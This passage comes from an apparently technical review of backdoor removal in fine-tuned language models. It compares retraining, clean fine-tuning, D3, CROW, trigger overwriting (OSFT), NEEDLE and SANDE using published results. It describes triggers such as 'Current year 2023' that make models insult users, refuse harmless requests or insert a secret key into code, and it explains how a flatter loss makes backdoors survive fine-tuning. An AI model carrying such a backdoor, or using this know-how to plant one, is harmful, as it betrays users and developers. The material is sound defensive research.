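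The usual objection to retraining is the amount of computation it takes. In the running example, fine-tuning Llama2-7b on Alpaca took about an hour on two processors. Repairing it took 20 minutes on the same two processors when the trigger was known, and 40 minutes on one processor when Li, Chen and colleagues treated the trigger as unknown. Both repairs therefore used about a third of the computation of the original fine-tuning. For the OpenOrca model, which took five hours to fine-tune, they used about a fifteenth.

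Those savings would matter for a very large model or for a company with hundreds of suspect models. For a single model of this size, they amount to a few hours of rented hardware, which is worth spending to avoid doubt about whether a repair worked. However, the retrained model has to be tested again before people use it. Retraining can also change answers unrelated to the backdoor, so an organisation that has already approved the suspect model may prefer a repair that leaves most of its behaviour alone.

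Later training stages are a more serious difficulty. Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with further training on human ratings or on automatically scored attempts at a task. If the poison entered early, the defender would have to repeat all the later training. For example, Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on human ratings that it has not released, so an outsider who found a backdoor from the model's supervised fine-tuning could not repeat the later training. Even the original developer might struggle if the ratings came from users whose conversations it has since deleted. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts, the training data may never have existed as a fixed dataset.

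Retraining is also difficult when different people have fine-tuned a model in stages. Suppose one person fine-tunes a base model on general instructions, another adapts the result to medicine, and a third adapts that model to a hospital's records. If the general instructions were poisoned, replacing that stage means repeating the later two, which also requires the medical data and the hospital records. Repairing the final model might need only a modest sample of prompts.

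**Small clean samples** are the best reason for repair. A defender may have too few examples to train a good model but enough to help fix one that already works. Zhang and colleagues assume a user who downloaded a third party's model because they lacked the full dataset or the hardware to train their own. Their method combines the suspect model's weights with those of the clean base model, then fine-tunes the result on a small clean set. The table compares this method with training the base model on 64 clean reviews. The figures for repaired models are averages over seven attacks, which all succeeded 100% of the time before the repair.

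| Task | Accuracy, base model trained on the full clean dataset | Accuracy, base model trained on 64 clean reviews | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 92.32% | 76.10% | 89.53% | 16.64% |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.59% | 69.46% | 91.56% | 17.92% |
| Amazon product reviews | 95.51% | 82.57% | 93.55% | 12.03% |

With only 64 reviews, retraining loses 13 to 24 percentage points of accuracy compared with using the full dataset, while repair loses two or three. Repair keeps most of what the suspect model learned from data the defender will never see. The remaining attack success rates look high, presumably in part because of ordinary error, since a model that misjudges one review in ten will sometimes give the attacker's label by accident.

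Li and Kim repair much larger models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and finish by fine-tuning them on about 200 clean examples. Someone could plausibly write or check that many by hand, but it would be a very small dataset for rebuilding a general assistant.

The argument for retraining holds for a defender who has everything retraining requires, but few do. Someone who downloads weights usually lacks the training data. A trainer with suspect data can't safely reuse all of it, and a user with a small trusted sample can't train a comparable model from it.

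### A customer who still has the data

*Lethe* considers a different defender, a customer who chooses a base model, collects a dataset and sends both to a company for training. The company dishonestly returns a backdoored model. Chen and colleagues give three examples: a user who rents cloud training, a firm that hires a contractor, and a research team that relies on another laboratory's processors. In each case the customer still has the original base model and all the data they supplied.

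The customer's data cover the whole legitimate training mixture but may have no connection to the backdoor. The company could have added poisoned examples the customer has never seen, or edited the weights directly. One of the attacks that Chen and colleagues test edits the weights using only about 15 examples. Searching the customer's dataset for poisoned examples would be pointless, because the attack happened after the customer handed over the data.

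The argument above implies that this customer should simply fine-tune again. Chen and colleagues rule that out by assuming that the customer lacks the computing power and can use only a small part of the clean data. Yet their repair begins by fine-tuning the clean base model with LoRA on about 10% of that data, which is a smaller version of the same retraining. The whole repair takes about 20 to 35 minutes. If the time grew in proportion to the data, training on all of it would take roughly three to six hours on the same hardware. The conventional fine-tuning defences in their comparison took over 150 minutes.

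For models of the size tested, a customer who can run the repair could probably retrain overnight. The assumption that the customer cannot retrain is more convincing when the model or dataset is much larger, or when the customer can borrow suitable hardware only briefly. A customer could also send the same data to a different training company. That would cost money and reveal the data to another outsider, who might be no more honest, but an attacker at the first company would have no influence over the second model.

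The case also depends on the dishonest company handing over the weights. If it offers the finished model only through an online service, as OpenAI does with its fine-tuned models, the customer can't repair the model this way. The customer still has the data, so the practical option is to train a new model elsewhere.

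## Ordinary fine-tuning on data from another domain

A defender who can't retrain a suspect model from its base and has no clean data from its fine-tuning mixture can download some other clean dataset and run ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and even a customer of a fine-tuning service can do this. Published results disagree about whether it works, with attack success rates (ASR) after repair ranging from about 1% to 100%.

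### The same dataset or a different one

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They planted the insult backdoor in four models by fine-tuning Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b each on poisoned versions of Alpaca and OpenOrca separately. They then tried to repair each model with in-domain and out-of-domain data. For in-domain repair, they used clean versions of the first 10,000 examples from the model's own fine-tuning dataset. For out-of-domain repair, they used the first 10,000 examples from the other dataset. In both cases, they measured ASR on prompts from the model's own fine-tuning dataset.

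Besides plain SFT, they tested Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the image-classifier method described earlier, which trains the suspect model to match a teacher model's attention maps (records of how strongly each part of the input draws on the others). Schematically, the defender minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \beta \sum_{l} D\big(A_l(\theta_{\text{teacher}}),\, A_l(\theta)\big),$$

where $A_l$ is the attention map at layer $l$, $D$ is a distance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. In the original method the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network. Li and colleagues describe theirs as a fine-tuned "pre-trained model" and list NAD among the methods that need a clean model, so their teacher may never have had the backdoor.

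They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on human preferences. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\gamma\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma$ is a constant and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model made before this training. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the frozen copy does. The preference data came from Anthropic's public collection of rated conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

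The table gives the ASR after each repair, in per cent.

| Training | Repair data | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 99.98 | 99.97 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| SFT | same dataset | 99.92 | 94.88 | 99.88 | 96.47 |
| SFT | other dataset | 5.66 | 1.15 | 98.59 | 99.05 |
| NAD | same dataset | 92.96 | 82.63 | 93.81 | 89.41 |
| NAD | other dataset | 0.02 | 0.01 | 97.02 | 0.01 |
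| DPO | preference data | 99.80 | 99.95 | 100.00 | 99.95 |

Data from the other dataset removed backdoors much better than data from the same dataset in five of eight comparisons, while the remaining three showed little difference or a small disadvantage. For Llama2, switching datasets turned almost complete failure into almost complete success with both SFT and NAD. For Qwen1.5, SFT on the other dataset did almost nothing, and for the model fine-tuned on OpenOrca it did slightly worse than SFT on the same dataset.

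The DPO results also show that training on data from another domain doesn't guarantee removal. Anthropic's preference data come from neither Alpaca nor OpenOrca, so they are out-of-domain for all four models, yet ASR never fell below 99.8%. The comparison with SFT is confounded, because the objective changed along with the data, and the DPO loss rewards only changes relative to a frozen copy that presumably had the backdoor too.

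A general shortage of clean examples also does not explain Qwen1.5's resistance. With 10,000 examples from either dataset, Li and colleagues' overwriting methods, which use a known trigger or triggered response, brought ASR below 0.4% on every model.

In a separate test, they trained Qwen1.5 to answer the same trigger with one of several insults chosen at random. SFT on the same dataset left ASR at 100%, and NAD left it at 99.98% or higher.

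### Domain or familiarity

The suspect model had already trained on most of the in-domain examples but none of the out-of-domain ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a different domain from the effect of unfamiliar examples.

The table offers weak evidence that in-domain repair is less effective when the model has seen the examples more often. Li and colleagues trained the Alpaca models for two passes through the data and the OpenOrca models for one. In-domain repair lowered ASR more for the OpenOrca models in all four comparisons. For Llama2 with SFT, for instance, ASR after repair was 94.88% with OpenOrca and 99.92% with Alpaca. This fits the idea that a model can still learn a little from examples it has seen only once. But the two datasets differ in other ways that could produce the same gap, and Li and colleagues give only one figure per case.

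Separating the two explanations would take four kinds of repair data, of which the experiment covered two.

| | Mostly seen in fine-tuning | Not seen in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same source as the poison** | In-domain repair by Li and colleagues | Held-out examples from the poisoned dataset |
| **Different source** | A clean dataset that the trainer mixed with the poisoned one | Out-of-domain repair by Li and colleagues |

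The held-out test would have been easy to run, since the OpenOrca test portion alone had 20,000 examples. Li and colleagues could have repaired the OpenOrca models with half of those and tested on the rest. If ASR had stayed near 95%, the source of the data would look more important than familiarity. If it had dropped to a few per cent, familiarity would look more important.

The case of a clean dataset mixed with a poisoned one matters more in practice. The invented company's defender faces this case, holding the public instruction set that makes up 60% of the mixture while the poison may be in the private support logs. If repair fails because the suspect model has already learned the repair data, that public set could be among the worst choices for plain SFT. An instruction dataset from outside the mixture might work better, even though it gives the defender no coverage. This is a guess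 from one confounded experiment, but it conflicts with the usual assumption that repair data should resemble the fine-tuning data as closely as possible.

Differences in format may also have contributed. Many OpenOrca prompts open with an instruction, such as a request to explain things to a five-year-old, and the trigger phrase in the poisoned samples also comes at the start of the prompt. Training an Alpaca model on OpenOrca might therefore teach it that it needn't respond to an unusual opening with an insult. By this explanation, SFT should work less well in the other direction, but SFT on Alpaca was even more effective for the Llama2 model fine-tuned on OpenOrca.

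### The missing learning rate

Comparisons of fine-tuning results also depend on the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights. Li and colleagues report planting the backdoor at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama2 and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for Qwen1.5, and overwriting with a known trigger at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both. They don't give a separate rate for the SFT baseline.

The omission affects how to interpret the difference between the two models. If the baseline used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ throughout, that was four times the rate used to plant the backdoor in Llama2 and the same as the rate used to plant it in Qwen1.5. This could explain part of Llama2's much better result. If the baseline reused the planting rates, Qwen1.5 kept its backdoor despite being fine-tuned at a higher rate than Llama2, so something other than the learning rate must explain the difference.

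Batch size, the number of examples in each update, complicates this further. Li and colleagues used a batch size of 4 for Llama2 and 8 for Qwen1.5 when planting the backdoor. If the repair used the same sizes, Llama2 would have received twice as many updates as Qwen1.5 from the same 10,000 examples.

If both repairs of a given model used the same settings, none of this can explain why Llama2 kept its backdoor after in-domain SFT, so the data did make a difference there. We don't know how large that difference would be at another learning rate, so 5.66% and 1.15% may not be typical results for out-of-domain SFT on Llama2.

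### Other tests of clean training

The strongest success outside that experiment comes from Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*. They planted backdoors in general-purpose models that users direct with a few worked examples in the prompt. The backdoor was meant to make the model give the attacker's chosen label whenever the text to be classified contained the trigger word, however the user had phrased the prompt. They then trained a backdoored 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on ordinary text that contained no classification examples.

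| Model | ASR | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the backdoor | 6% | 83% |
| With the backdoor | 97% | 93% |
| After training on OpenWebText (web pages) | 13% | 86% |
| After training on BooksCorpus (books) | 6% | 87% |
| After training on Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 37% | 73% |

About 500 steps of fine-tuning were enough, compared with 400,000 for the original pretraining, and the number needed didn't seem to grow when the attacker had spent longer training the backdoor. Even before anyone tampered with it, the model gave the attacker's label by mistake 6% of the time. Relative to that baseline, fine-tuning on BooksCorpus removed the backdoor completely, while fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left a good part of it.

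The accuracy column suggests that the repair worked by undoing the fine-tuning as a whole. The attacker's fine-tuning, which included clean examples of the task, had raised accuracy from 83% to 93%, and training on books or web pages reversed more than half of that gain. This loss matters little to a user who wanted a general model, but it matters more to a defender who wants to keep what the model learned from fine-tuning.

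The attack may also have been unusually easy to undo. Kandpal and colleagues wanted the model to keep its other abilities, so they planted the backdoor with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{base}} \rVert_2,$$

in which the last term penalises distance from the original weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$. The backdoored weights therefore stayed relatively close to clean ones. Ordinary web pages and books are also much like the text on which developers pretrain such models, so training on them could plausibly draw the weights back. They are out-of-domain relative to the fine-tuning data but hardly foreign to the base model.

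The best-known negative result is in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study whose backdoor "Current year 2023" is based on. According to Li and colleagues, the study found that the backdoor survived both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They say that their out-of-domain results contradict this. But SFT also failed in six of their eight runs, and the two successes, both with Llama2, show only that it doesn't always fail.

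A control run in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* comes closest to the missing test on new examples from the same source. The main experiments, on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon models, used FineWeb-Edu text both to plant the backdoors and to remove them one at a time. In each removal run, 1% of the samples contained the targeted trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. The control used the same kind of text without triggers, and the attack success rate didn't fall.

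Too little training can't fully explain why ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor, because the removal runs had the same budget of 20 steps, each with 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 84 million tokens in total. A removal run suppressed the backdoor it targeted when roughly 200 of its 20,480 passages contained the trigger. Training on the rest of the text without those passages had no measurable effect on the backdoor.

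The control therefore suggests that new examples aren't enough when they come from the same source. This is consistent with the Llama2 results, because a model trained on a large sample of educational web pages will predict another sample from the same collection about equally well. Text can therefore be new to the model without being hard to predict. The run used more recent models than Llama2 and Qwen1.5, but it doesn't replicate the dataset comparison because it used only one dataset.

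Li and Kim tested a much smaller repair, with 200 clean samples and five passes. Across five attacks that made Llama-2-7B-Chat insult the user, they report an average ASR of 28.16% before SFT and 29.96% after it. The five results they list actually average 29.16%, but with either figure, the repair did not lower the average ASR. Three of the attacks worked less than 15% of the time before SFT, while the two strongest rose from 59.3% to 60.0% and from 60.0% to 63.5%.

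Those figures are for training all the weights at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. When Li and Kim trained a LoRA adapter on the same 200 samples at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the five results averaged about 10%. The 200 clean samples therefore seem fairly effective when judged by the adapter result alone, but useless when judged by the full-weight result alone.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

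The absence of the trigger from clean data can't by itself explain these failures, because the trigger was also absent in the experiments that succeeded. A better explanation has to account for why clean training sometimes breaks the backdoor.

Let $L_{\text{clean}}$ be the loss on the repair data, and let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered prompts with the attacker's response as the target. A low $L_{\text{bd}}$ means that the backdoor works, so the defender wants it to rise. One step of gradient descent on the clean data, with learning rate $\eta$, changes it by approximately

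$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

This is close to zero if either gradient is close to zero. The clean gradient is small when the model already predicts the repair data well, as with familiar examples. The backdoor gradient is small when the model has learned the backdoor thoroughly. Li and colleagues found that the probability of the insult approached 100% in their backdoored Llama2 when the trigger was present, which leaves almost no gradient. So clean training barely affects a strong backdoor at the start of a repair, whatever data is used.

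The backdoor can weaken only once the weights have moved far enough for the curvature of the loss to matter. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, develop this argument for image classifiers. If the suspect weights $\theta_0$ are at a minimum of the backdoor loss, then for nearby weights $\theta$

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta_0),$$

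where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_{\text{bd}}$ at $\theta_0$. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the backdoor loss about four times as much. Fine-tuning that stops after a short distance can reach a place where both losses are low, at which point the clean data give it no reason to go further.

To test this, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers containing four different backdoors on all the clean samples available to them, so that a shortage of data couldn't be the cause. They then measured the clean and backdoor losses along the straight line from the suspect weights to the fine-tuned ones, and for the same distance beyond. Between the two sets of weights, the clean loss fell while the backdoor loss stayed low for three of the four attacks. Slightly past the fine-tuned weights, the backdoor loss rose substantially and ASR dropped, with little harm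 to the clean loss, so fine-tuning had often moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

They also made the backdoor harder to remove by training it into a flatter region of the loss, where the same change in the weights raises $L_{\text{bd}}$ less. For BadNets, a simple image backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning cut ASR to 1.48% without this flattening. With three increasing degrees of flattening, it left ASR at 26.30%, 33.01% and 71.24%, as expected.

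The mathematics does not fully support the claim that moving the weights far enough removes a backdoor. At a minimum of the loss, the curvature can be zero in some directions, and the weights could move a long way in those directions without affecting the backdoor. The approximation also holds only near the starting point. The evidence comes from image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, rather than language models.

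Even so, the argument can explain much of what happened with language models. Llama2 would have had more to learn from the other dataset than from its own, so its weights would have moved further. In the GPT-Neo attack, the penalty kept the backdoored weights close to the clean ones, so they had only a short distance to return. Fine-tuning on Li and Kim's 200 samples moved the weights little at a low learning rate and more at a higher one.

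This account is harder to apply to Adam, the optimiser Li and colleagues used. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so small gradients don't automatically produce small steps. On familiar data, gradients from different batches probably point in different directions, so the steps would partly cancel out and the weights would change little overall. This argument is less rigorous than the one for plain gradient descent.

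Qwen1.5 is the hardest case to explain. Its exam scores changed by less than one percentage point after out-of-domain SFT, while those of the Llama2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca rose by 7 to 16 points. This suggests that training on the other dataset changed Qwen1.5 very little, perhaps because it already predicted both datasets well. However, scores for the Llama2 model fine-tuned on OpenOrca also moved by only about one or two points, and its backdoor disappeared. Li and colleagues don't report the loss on the repair data before training or how far the weights moved, which would help test this explanation.

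### Changing the objective

If clean training stops too soon, a defender can change the objective so that it doesn't. Wei and colleagues' method, D3, rewards distance directly. It minimises

$$-\,d(\theta_s, \theta_{0,s}) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\theta_s$ is a chosen part of the weights, $\theta_{0,s}$ is the same part of the suspect model and $d$ measures the distance between them. While the clean loss is below the threshold $\epsilon$, the second term is zero and training simply pushes the weights away from where they started. Once the clean loss exceeds $\epsilon$, the penalty begins to hold the model back, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

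Familiar clean examples are a problem in SFT, where all the change in the weights comes from them, but not in D3, where they only limit the damage. Wei and colleagues measured distance only in the linear layers, to reduce overfitting to a small sample. They also held the overall size of those weights constant, because training could otherwise have gained distance by scaling them up or down, which leaves a classifier's choice of label nearly unchanged.

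Each method used a clean in-domain sample equal to 5% of the training set. Across seven attacks on a classifier of small photographs, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average attack success rate from 96.91% to 38.86%, and D3 lowered it to 0.46%. Average accuracy was about 92% with both. Even with in-domain data, the results of ordinary fine-tuning varied by attack, with the success rate falling below 3% for three of the seven but staying at 96% for another.

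D3 relies on a limit on clean loss, which is its weak point for a defender without in-domain data. Data from another domain can show that the model still handles that domain, but can't reveal the loss of abilities that the data don't test. Such losses are a risk because D3's objective pushes the weights away from their starting values. Wei and colleagues replaced the real clean sample with 2,500 synthetic images, after which ASR was between 0.04% and 1.11% for three attacks and accuracy stayed within half a point. However, those images closely imitated the training set, so the result is little evidence of how D3 would perform with data from a different domain.

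CROW, a method for language models by Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), adds a different kind of pressure. It fine-tunes on clean examples while penalising inconsistency in the model's internal states, on the theory that a backdoor disturbs them. In outline the objective is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta),$$

where $R$ measures the inconsistency and $\alpha$ its weight. Even if the model already predicts every clean answer well, $R$ can still supply a gradient. So, like D3, CROW doesn't depend on the clean examples being unfamiliar.

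Li and Kim question how much of CROW's reported success comes from its consistency term. The original implementation trained adapters at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, five to ten times the usual rate for LoRA. When they reran CROW at ordinary rates, it became much less effective. Fine-tuning on CROW's data at $10^{-3}$ without the consistency term also reduced ASR significantly. They conclude that a considerable part of the reported gain comes from the learning rate.

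In their main experiments, they also ran CROW and plain SFT on the same 200 samples with standard settings. The table shows average ASR over five attacks, recalculated from the individual results because three of the printed averages are wrong.

| Model and triggered response | Before repair | SFT, all weights | CROW, all weights | SFT, LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, insults | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 10.2% |
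| Llama-2-13B-Chat, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, insults | 57.8% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 52.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 69.9% |

CROW beat full-weight SFT in every row, by 5 to 31 percentage points, so the consistency term does seem to help at an ordinary learning rate. But plain SFT of an adapter, at 20 times the learning rate of full-weight SFT, came within two points of CROW every time. An adapter also restricts which changes training can make, so the higher learning rate may not be the only reason it did better than full-weight SFT. Still, a defender could have obtained nearly all of CROW's benefit in these tests without changing the training objective.

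Neither approach reliably removed the backdoors, particularly those that made the model refuse ordinary requests. A higher learning rate might have worked better, but it would have risked damaging the model. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure the attack success rate (ASR) to decide when to stop.

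## Repair when the trigger or the response is known

A defender who has learned the trigger, perhaps from an incident or a detection tool, can train directly on triggered prompts, which ordinary clean data don't contain. The repair data then matter much less.

### Overwriting a known trigger

Li and colleagues call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The defender takes a clean pair, inserts the trigger into the prompt and leaves the response alone. In the running example, the clean prompt asks for the data type of the Everest sentence, and the clean response is "The data type of the given information is a string." The repair pair has the same response, but its prompt begins with "Current year 2023". The defender converts a whole clean dataset $\mathcal{D}$ in this way and runs ordinary SFT on the result, which minimises

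$$L_{\text{OSFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(y \mid \tau(x)).$$

Li and colleagues list the triggered response $r_t$ as known, but it doesn't appear in this loss, so the defender needs only the trigger and a supply of good answers. A defender who has prompts without answers can generate the answers with a frozen copy of the suspect model, which is a form of self-distillation.

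Inserting the trigger also avoids the problem of familiar data. After a triggered prompt, the suspect model gives "You" a probability near 1 as the first word, while the repair pair has "The" in that position. The gradient with respect to the output scores is therefore close to +1 for "You" and −1 for "The", about as large as it can get. It is this large even though the model has already trained on the Everest question, because few or none of its training examples pair the trigger with a good answer. Most of the correction probably happens at the first few words, since a model that has written "The data type of" is likely to continue sensibly.

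The usual alternative is gradient ascent, which trains a model to make an unwanted output less probable. Applied to the insult followed by the ordinary answer, it would minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[\log p_\theta(r_t \mid \tau(x)) + \log p_\theta(y \mid \tau(x), r_t)\big].$$

Li and colleagues object that this also unlearns the good answer $y$, the second term. The defender could drop that term and penalise only the insult, but then training wouldn't favour the right answer over "You are dumb". Gradient ascent also starts slowly, because there is almost no gradient while the insult's probability is near 1. And because a log probability has no lower limit, the loss can keep falling long after the insult has become improbable. OSFT instead starts with a large gradient that shrinks as the good answer becomes probable. Li and colleagues didn't run gradient ascent in their experiments,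 so the case against it is only theoretical.

With 10,000 clean examples, OSFT left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.02% or lower in all eight tests, whether the examples came from the poisoned dataset or the other dataset. Plain SFT left it above 94% in six of the eight, though its unreported learning rate could account for some of the difference.

A later comparison by Kim and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They repaired two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, with the same 100 Alpaca examples and the same training settings, once without the trigger and once with it. They tested three triggered responses: an insult, a refusal of harmless requests, and a fixed line of code with a made-up secret key, which the model added to programs it wrote. Each response had two versions, one triggered by the string "BadMagic" and one by a prefix giving the current year. The table shows the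 range of ASR over both models and both triggers.

| Triggered response | Before repair | SFT without the trigger | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1% |
| Refusal | 97.5–100% | 92–100% | 0.5% |
| Secret key in code | 98.5–99% | 95–99% | 84–91.5% |

Inserting the trigger almost completely removed the refusal backdoors, which plain SFT had barely affected. There was less room to improve on the insult backdoors because plain SFT had already removed most of them. But OSFT barely weakened the backdoor that inserted the key.

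The likely reason is that this backdoor had a second condition. Kim and colleagues had trained the models to insert the key only when a prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code. The training data had normal answers to other requests containing the trigger. Alpaca consists mostly of general instructions, so a typical OSFT pair would have taught the model to do what it already did. The models did change very little. Kim and colleagues measured how much repair changed each model's next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. After OSFT, the divergence for Gemma was about 0.05 per token on triggered coding prompts, compared with 3.6 and 5.5 on triggered prompts for the two insult backdoors.

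The key also appears partway through an answer, which may make it harder to overwrite than an insult at the start. Running OSFT on coding prompts would show how much each factor contributes, but Kim and colleagues used Alpaca throughout.

The repair prompts have to activate the backdoor, but they don't have to come from the fine-tuning mixture. A defender who knows the trigger can find suitable prompts without seeing the mixture, by inserting the trigger into many kinds of prompt and noting which ones produce the attacker's response. Suppose all the poison in the invented company's mixture came from the private support logs. If the trigger also works on general instructions, the public instruction set could be enough to remove the backdoor. If it works only on support questions, the defender needs those, but someone could write a hundred by hand.

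### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose NEEDLE, which edits the weights by formula instead of training on good answers. A language model keeps a vector of activations for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and, for each case, averages these vectors over the answer tokens at each layer. To get the backdoor direction $b$ at a layer, the defender takes the difference between the two averages, removes any part parallel to the average without the trigger, and rescales the result to length 1.

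Let $W$ be a matrix that produces the layer's output. Replacing $W$ with $W - bb^{\top}W$ stops it from adding anything in the backdoor direction $b$. On a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, this edit cut ASR from 100% to 5.5%. But the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests.

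To protect refusals, Kim and colleagues estimate four refusal directions from the model's refused and compliant answers to harmful prompts. With these as the columns of a matrix $R$, the part of $b$ outside them is $u = (I - RR^{\top})b$, and the edit becomes

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}.$$

The new matrix satisfies $b^{\top}W' = 0$ because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u \rVert^2$, so its output has no component along the backdoor direction. It also satisfies $R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$ because $R^{\top}u = 0$, so its output along the refusal directions is unchanged for any given input. But edits to earlier layers change the inputs to later ones, so the method goes through layers 12 to 34 in order and adds a small correction at each layer to restore the refusal activations.

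Before the edit, the six attacks on each model succeeded about 99% of the time on average. NEEDLE lowered the average success rate to 1.67% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen, and the rate for all four versions of the code backdoor to 0%. It did worst on refusal backdoors, leaving success rates of 11.5% and 15.5% on Qwen, where OSFT left 0.5%. When the triggered response is a refusal, much of the backdoor direction lies among the directions the edit is designed to preserve.

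NEEDLE needs neither the base model nor the fine-tuning mixture, and the suspect model generates its own answers to the prompts. In the experiments, though, the prompts were in-domain. For the insult and refusal backdoors, they came from Alpaca and WildGuardMix (a collection of harmful and harmless requests), which the attack data also drew on. For the code backdoor, Kim and colleagues used coding prompts from the same source as the poisoned ones, excluding those used to train or evaluate the attack. NEEDLE's 0% and OSFT's 84–91.5% on that backdoor therefore reflect different data as well as different methods. Prompts from other sources might well yield a similar direction if they activate the backdoor, but Kim and colleagues didn't test any.

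### When only the response is known

A company's support staff might see a model insult customers without knowing what triggers the insults. Li and colleagues developed SANDE (Simulate and Eliminate) for this case. It first finds a substitute for the trigger and then overwrites the substitute.

The substitute is a soft prompt. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of such vectors that training can set to any values, so they needn't correspond to real words. Li and colleagues call theirs a parrot prompt. They place it before each clean prompt, freeze the model's weights and adjust only the soft prompt $s$ to minimise

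$$L_{\text{simulate}}(s) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid s \oplus x),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two inputs. In the second stage, they freeze the soft prompt and train the model to give the clean answers despite it:

$$L_{\text{eliminate}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log p_\theta(y \mid s \oplus x).$$

In the Everest example, the first stage adjusts $s$ until the model responds to $s$ and the question with "You are stupid". The second stage keeps that $s$ and trains the model to respond to the same input by saying that the sentence is a string. Neither stage includes "Current year 2023".

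A variant called SANDE-P uses only the first token of the response, here "You", in the first stage. The table gives the percentage ASR for the real trigger after each repair.

| Method | Repair data | Llama2, Alpaca | Llama2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFT | same dataset | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OSFT | other dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
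| SANDE | same dataset | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| SANDE | other dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| SANDE-P | same dataset | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| SANDE-P | other dataset | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The highest figure is 0.34%, and the choice of repair data made almost no difference. This is a very large improvement for Qwen1.5, whose backdoor had survived plain SFT on both datasets.

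It isn't obvious that SANDE should work. A soft prompt is flexible enough that it could probably make even a clean model write "You are stupid", for instance by acting as an instruction to be rude. Training the model to ignore such a prompt might leave the backdoor intact. Presumably the first stage finds something close to the trigger because the suspect model already has a strong route to that exact phrase, and using it is easier than finding another. The evidence for this is indirect. The real trigger stopped working even though the repair never used it.

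SANDE-P is more surprising, because many good answers begin with "You". Li and colleagues present it as a method for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the response, but they supplied the correct first token of the response in their experiments. They assume, without testing this, that a detection tool or a person reading the model's answers would find part of the response. Repair with the learned prompts also generally lowered exam scores more than repair with the real trigger did.

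Li and colleagues got similar results with other backdoors. They planted four other pairs of trigger and response in Qwen1.5 models fine-tuned on Alpaca, including "Hi, I'm Bob" with "What's wrong with you", and repaired the models with OpenOrca. SANDE and SANDE-P brought ASR to zero for three pairs and to about 1.3% for the fourth. Both also brought it to zero when the response was a random one of several insults. On a Llama2 model, SANDE-P's ASR stayed at or below 0.04% when they moved the soft prompt to later positions in the input.

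### Repeating the search

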